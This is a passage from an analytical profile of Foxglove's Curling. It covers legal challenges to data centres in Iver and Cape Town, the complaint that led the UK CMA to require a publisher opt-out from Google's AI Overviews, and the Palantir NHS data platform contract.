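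The government did not concede that the data centre needed an EIA. A minister could have secured the measures properly, or given better reasons, and again decided that no EIA was needed. Nor did the government accept the claimants' most far-reaching argument, that a screening must count the emissions from powering the servers. Leigh Day's *Government admits to “serious error” as permission granted for legal case* (2026) states that ministers admitted their decision against an assessment had been wrong, but the quoted parts of the letter do not go that far. Foxglove's *UK Government admits “serious error” in forcing through hyperscale data centre* is closer to the letter because it concentrates on the lack of binding commitments. Curling's remark about ministers "blindly accepting tech companies' magical promises" is rude but describes the error fairly well. In the same statement she called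 for a mandatory EIA for every data centre, a political demand that nothing in the letter supports.

The case continued after the letter because only the court could quash the permission, and Greystoke, as a party to the claim, was entitled to defend it. At the High Court on 22 January, Greystoke's barrister, Jonathan Welch, said the claim rested on a "false premise" and should be thrown out. The government sent no one to the hearing. Wolfe asked for permission to argue the remaining grounds, and the judge, Sir Peter Lane, let the claim proceed on all grounds. A full hearing was due later in the year, according to Tobin in *UK court gives go-ahead to challenge to large data centre*.

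### The outcome at Iver

In April 2026 Greystoke also conceded, accepting that a contract with the council would have to make its environmental measures binding. Foxglove's *Government concedes Woodlands data centre case!* (2026) presented this as a victory.

It is unclear whether the court quashed the July 2025 permission. In January, Gowling WLG predicted that the court would almost certainly quash it by consent, and that ministers would then have to decide the appeal again and would probably refuse it. But neither Foxglove nor Global Action Plan mentioned a quashing order, a full hearing or a new decision when they announced the outcome in April. In Global Action Plan's *Landmark data centre case sets precedent for binding environmental protections* (2026), the organisation's head of campaigns, Oliver Hayes, welcomed the renewable energy commitments for Woodlands Park but said that the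 community still had to put up with the data centre as a neighbour. A local residents' association complained in the same announcement, "We are being sold out". The claimants most likely won enforceable promises without stopping the project.

Foxglove says that the government's concession "establishes the precedent" that developers' environmental claims must be enforceable. It set no legal precedent, because no judge ruled on the point, just as no judge had ruled on the visa algorithm. But it has had some practical effect. Gowling WLG and Burges Salmon, which advise developers, responded to it by telling them to make mitigation legally binding before they get permission.

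The unanswered question about server emissions may arise again. Business Quarter's *Data centre planning faces emissions challenge* (2026), published on 7 December, reports that Foxglove is preparing to challenge another data centre, at Houghton Regis in Bedfordshire. Central Bedfordshire Council gave it full permission on 27 October without an EIA, and the Guardian has reported that Amazon will occupy it. The council stands by its decision. Because a council, not a minister, granted the permission, the challenge would be an ordinary judicial review.

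Curling wants much more than enforceable promises. In her August statement, she said no hyperscale data centre should get approval unless its developer also builds enough new renewable generation and storage to power it completely, and commits to not draining local water supplies. She was especially worried about developers who plan private gas-fired power stations to avoid the grid queue. She also argued that ministers and councils already have the power to impose such conditions and need not wait for the government's promised national policy on data centres.

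### The appeal in Cape Town

Foxglove's second data centre case is in South Africa. On 14 July 2026 Cape Town's Municipal Planning Tribunal approved a change of land use near the city's airport that would let the US company Equinix build one or two data centres. The development would need more than 170 megawatts, nearly twice the demand of the Iver site. The application omitted its expected water use and emissions. The landowner argued that those details belonged in a later site development plan, according to allAfrica's *Giant Data Centres Get the First Green Light From Cape Town Tribunal* (2026).

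The dispute resembles the one at Iver, where ministers also approved a scheme first and left important environmental details for later. In mid-September Foxglove and the Housing Assembly, a South African housing movement, appealed. They said the tribunal had wrongly treated the matter as simple rezoning and that nobody had consulted the surrounding communities, where many residents lack reliable water and electricity. They had obtained Equinix's response to their objection only days before the hearing, through an access to information request. One tribunal member had voted against the approval, as Hegarty (2026) notes in *Foxglove and housing campaigners appeal against Cape Town hyperscale data centre*. Equinix has said it will be fully transparent when it submits its site plan.

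Curling's documented part in the appeal is small. The Legal Resources Centre, a South African organisation, represents both appellants. Curling, speaking for Foxglove, said that Cape Town should allow no new data centres until the city had the full facts about their effect on the environment and critical resources. The appeal is to the city's own planning appeals authority, not a court. In September the deputy mayor declined to comment on the appeal's merits while it was pending.

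## Curling as public spokesperson on Google's AI Overviews and Palantir in the NHS

Curling has spoken for Foxglove throughout its dispute with Google over AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above Google's ordinary search results. Google launched them in Britain in August 2024. On 30 June 2025 Foxglove complained about them to the European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). It was joined by the Independent Publishers Alliance, whose members are small publishers, and the Movement for an Open Web, which represents businesses that want a more competitive internet. The competition law firm Preiskel & Co supported the three groups, so Curling was again the client's spokesperson rather than its solicitor.

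### How AI Overviews use publishers' work

Google's crawler, Googlebot, visits websites and copies their pages into an index. Google uses this index for both its ordinary search results and its AI Overviews. When someone asks a question, Google's system finds relevant pages in the index and a language model writes an answer from them, a process engineers call grounding.

Before 2024, a resident who searched for the rules of a new parking scheme would probably have clicked on a local newspaper's guide, and the newspaper would have earned money from the adverts beside it. Now Google can put the rules in a summary, with a link to the newspaper that many people won't follow.

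The three groups argued in Foxglove's *Google's interference with freedom of speech and consumer access to news* (2025) that publishers had no real way to opt out of AI Overviews. A site that blocked Googlebot would drop out of Google search, which handles more than 90 per cent of UK searches. Google's separate control, Google-Extended, covered other AI products, such as the Gemini assistant, but not AI Overviews.

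Curling later said that leaving search had been "the only way to stop Google stealing your work". This is not quite right, because a publisher could also add a "nosnippet" tag to a page, which kept it out of the summaries but removed the description under its link in the ordinary results. According to the CMA's *Consultation* (2026), Google's own research from 2019 found that a similar display cut traffic to publishers by 45 per cent. The error barely weakens Curling's argument, because few news sites could withstand the loss of traffic from either option.

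Documents from a US antitrust trial showed that Google had considered letting publishers stay in search while keeping their work out of AI answers, but had decided that this was a "hard red line" (Tobitt, 2025, *Urgent bid lodged with UK regulator to stop Google AI Overviews*).

### The traffic figures

Google did not tell publishers how many of their clicks came from AI Overviews, so the complainants had to rely on outside estimates.

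| Producer | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritas, a search analytics firm | Click rates with an overview, May 2024 | 40–50% lower on desktop, 45–57% lower on mobile |
| Ahrefs, a marketing data company | Click rate for the top result when an overview appears, March 2024 to March 2025 | 34.5% lower |
| MailOnline | Its own click rate when an overview appears | 56.1% lower on desktop, 48.2% lower on mobile |
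| Similarweb, a web traffic company | Interviews with 25 publishers and its own traffic data | Many publishers reported falls of 70% or more |

The first three rows cover clicks on searches that show an overview, not a publisher's total traffic. The complainants say about 19 per cent of UK results pages show one. A newspaper that gets 1,000 clicks a day from Google would lose 100 of them, or 10 per cent, if a fifth of the searches behind them started to show an overview and clicks on those searches halved. That would hurt a business with thin margins, but it is much smaller than the drops of "up to 79%" that Foxglove mentioned, without naming a source, in a June 2026 press release. A fall of that size is plausible for a particular search, but claiming it for a whole website would require much better evidence.

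Google had said it aimed not to show AI Overviews for "hard news", so Foxglove also commissioned Authoritas to test whether news searches produced them. Overviews appeared for 25 of 200 searches on current stories and 37 of 122 on older ones. The complainants called Google's statement "wholly untrue", which is too strong, because Google met its aim in seven out of eight searches on current stories. The result for older stories matters more, since publishers also earn money from their archives.

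They also overstated evidence from a US lawsuit, writing that Google "admits" in it that AI answers reduce visits to publishers. Their source was the claim filed by Google's opponent, the education company Chegg, which cited a paper by a Google researcher.

Google told Tobitt that it sends "billions of clicks" to websites each day and that AI features give people new ways to discover them. Its head of search, Elizabeth Reid, had said that in its biggest markets, overviews increased use of Google by more than 10 per cent for the kinds of query that show them. Both statements could be true even if publishers are losing readers, because people can search more often while clicking on fewer links.

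### What the CMA ordered

The CMA was already considering an opt-out when the complaint arrived. About a week earlier, it had proposed giving Google "strategic market status", which lets the CMA set rules for a company with entrenched market power, and had suggested that publishers might be able to opt out of AI Overviews while staying in search results. Foxglove mainly wanted the CMA to act quickly. The complainants asked for interim measures, which are temporary orders, and Curling said the news industry could not wait for a long consultation.

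The CMA designated Google in October 2025, published its proposals on 28 January 2026 and imposed the final requirement on 3 June. In Foxglove's *UK regulator action on Google must secure meaningful urgent opt-out*, Curling welcomed the January proposals but asked the CMA to stop Google from demoting publishers that opted out.

The final decision, the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), includes that protection. Google must let publishers withhold their pages from AI features in search and from its other AI services, and must not rank them lower in ordinary results for doing so. The opt-out covers grounding and training, including fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular job. Publishers can apply it to a single page or a section of a site. Google does not have to remove material its models have already learned from, and it can still use opted-out pages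 if they appear in open-source datasets.

Google must also give publishers clear data on how people engage with their work in AI search features and explain how it uses that work. It must take reasonable steps to credit sources accurately and give readers a clear way to reach them. The complainants had asked for fair compensation, but the CMA did not order Google to pay publishers. It said it would bring forward further measures if publishers still could not get a fair exchange.

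Many publishers, including the BBC and the Guardian's owner, thought Google should have to run separate crawlers for search and AI. Publishers could then block the AI crawler themselves and monitor what each crawler collected, instead of relying on Google to respect a setting. The CMA refused to require this. It considered separate crawlers about as effective as better controls, and someone would have to check Google's systems either way, because Google could still pass pages between them. Separate crawlers would also cost far more, because Google would have to duplicate much of its crawling and websites would have to handle the extra visits. The CMA relied partly on Google's own cost estimates, which some respondents disputed.

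In Foxglove's *UK regulator says Google must give journalists opt-out from AI theft*, Curling welcomed the decision but made two main criticisms. She said Google could "mark its own homework", because the CMA had dropped its plan for an independent report on Google's initial compliance. The CMA will instead check Google's own reports and can commission an outside expert if it has concerns. This is the stronger of the two criticisms, because publishers cannot see inside Google's systems.

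Curling also said there was no reason to give Google nine months to comply, but the CMA allowed nine months only for page-level controls. It gave Google six months for most of the duties, which took effect in early December 2026. Google introduced an opt-out in June, on the day of the decision, and made it available worldwide, according to *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026).

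### The charge of theft

Since July 2025, Curling has accused Google of "stealing" journalists' work, and by June 2026 she was calling it "theft". Copying an article is not theft under English law, because a newspaper still has its article after Google copies it. Theft requires dishonestly taking someone's property with the intention of permanently depriving them of it.

What she describes is closer to copyright infringement. The complainants argued that publishers had let Google copy their pages for search and had never freely agreed to any other use. But they stated in a footnote that their complaint was under competition law, not copyright law. The CMA did not settle the copyright question either, and described its requirement as independent of copyright policy, which the government was still working on. It also did not need to find that Google had broken competition law because, as it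 told journalists, strategic market status does not imply anti-competitive conduct.

Google replied that publishers "have control over what content appears in Search", including AI Overviews. Before June 2026, publishers had that control only if they accepted the drawbacks of "nosnippet" or left search. The complainants could also point to France, where the competition authority had fined Google €250 million for breaches that included training its Bard chatbot on press content without telling publishers.

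The word "theft" is also hard to reconcile with the opt-out Curling wanted, which would let Google use the work of anyone who doesn't opt out. If taking the work is theft, Google should have to ask first. Some respondents to the CMA, including the Daily Mail's publisher and Foxglove's partner the Movement for an Open Web, did ask for a system of explicit consent.

### Why some publishers still object

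On 10 July 2026 Preiskel & Co wrote to the CMA on behalf of four organisations, including both of Foxglove's partners in the original complaint, arguing that the remedy was inadequate. Foxglove was not among the named senders. According to the Independent Media Association, one of the four, their main objection was that when a publisher opts out, its work is removed from the overview but the overview still appears.

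If the local newspaper withdraws its parking guide, Google can write the summary from a rival's article or the council's website and still place it above the newspaper's link. The newspaper then loses its mention in the summary and gets no readers back. Opting out would put pressure on Google only if enough publishers did it to make the summaries worse, and each has a reason to wait for the others to opt out first.

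The objection is strong for information that many sites carry, but weaker for exclusive reporting, which a publisher can now withhold page by page while leaving routine articles in. The CMA accepts that some publishers may feel unable to opt out and plans to monitor whether Google starts paying for content.

The four organisations wanted users to be able to switch off overviews and asked for a formal competition investigation that could help publishers seek redress for past losses. They also asked the CMA to pause its new rules until a tribunal could consider them together. A pause would have delayed the legal right to opt out, which two of the signatories had called urgent a year earlier.

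### The European Commission's investigation

The Commission opened a formal investigation on 9 December 2025 into whether Google pays publishers too little or sets unfair conditions for keeping their work out of AI summaries (Sinico, 2025, *EU opens antitrust inquiry over Google's AI search summaries*). Unlike the CMA's requirement, this investigation could end in a ruling that Google broke the law and a fine of up to 10 per cent of its global revenue.

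In July 2026 the Commission asked publishers whether they would use Google's new opt-out and what would persuade them to. The investigation was still open at the end of October, when five French publishing and digital marketing groups announced their own complaint (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*).

Foxglove and its partners had also invoked Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that stops the largest platforms from favouring their own services in rankings. On 23 July 2026, the European Commission found Google's parent company, Alphabet, in breach of that article in *Case DMA.100193*. But the case concerned services such as shopping and flight comparison, and the finding did not cover AI Overviews.

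### Palantir's NHS contract

Foxglove's dispute with Palantir goes back to the 2020 Covid-19 data store and openDemocracy's legal claim, which Curling ran in 2021. In November 2023 NHS England awarded a Palantir-led consortium a £330 million contract for the Federated Data Platform (FDP), which connects data held by different parts of the health service.

Foxglove, the patient group Just Treatment, the Doctors' Association UK and the National Pensioners Convention responded with a pre-action letter. Foxglove's *Legal action launched* argued that the platform had no legal basis unless ministers went back to Parliament and explained how the data flows would comply with the law. It also complained of contradictory answers on whether patients could opt out. An NHS official told the BBC that patients could not opt out but could ask their hospital questions. The government said that identifying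 details would be removed from data used for purposes beyond direct care. Foxglove replied that detailed medical records are fairly easy to re-identify. NHS England and Palantir have maintained that the NHS controls the data and that the company can use it only on the NHS's instructions.

The platform went ahead, and by 2026 the argument was mostly about whether it worked. NHS England had published a figure of 111,589 additional patients treated in operating theatres, but it wrote in its methodology document that this came from comparing hospitals before and after they adopted the software, and that "we cannot therefore draw conclusions about cause and effect". A hospital might also treat more patients because it had hired surgeons or reopened a ward. Foxglove's *UK Government and Palantir must correct public record* asked the health secretary to withdraw the benefits page and publish results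 from hospitals that did not use the tools.

That comparison is the right one to request. But Foxglove's advocacy director, Donald Campbell, went too far in saying that the caveat "fatally undermines" the claims of benefit. The caveat means only that the published figures cannot show whether the software helped, so it may still have done so.

The contract had a break clause for early 2027, and the government reviewed whether to use it. On 16 November 2026 ministers announced they would keep the contract until March 2029 and then end it. The health minister James Frith said this would give the NHS time to reduce its "over-dependence" on one supplier, according to Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026). A new tender will start in late 2027 (Stan, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, 2026). In *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (2026), Foxglove's Hegarty called the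 news a possible step forward but objected to two more years of payments. Campbell and Hegarty, not Curling, spoke for Foxglove in these 2026 exchanges.

### Curling's argument about technology companies

Curling's case against Google is mainly about its power. She says that a company with 90 per cent of the search market can set terms that nobody would accept from a smaller one, and that Google then uses publishers' work to compete with them for readers. She argues that this harms publishers first and the public later, when there are fewer journalists to hold governments and companies to account.

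This argument holds even if AI Overviews are accurate, because perfect summaries would give readers even less reason to visit the original articles. The common complaint that AI search gets things wrong, by contrast, becomes weaker as the models improve.

In her statements on Google, Curling says little about the people who use the summaries. Many of them presumably like getting a quick answer, and a fair assessment would weigh that benefit against the harm to publishers. According to the written complaint, however, users never chose the summaries and cannot easily turn them off. That is a good reason to offer an off switch, but it does not show that most people would use one.

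Consent is central to Curling's position. She wants people to be able to withhold it without being punished, which is why she repeatedly raised demotion in search. She also distrusts promises that nobody outside a company can check, and asked for independent audits of Google much as she had asked for binding conditions on data centres. Her statements on Google do not discuss the wider risks of advanced AI.
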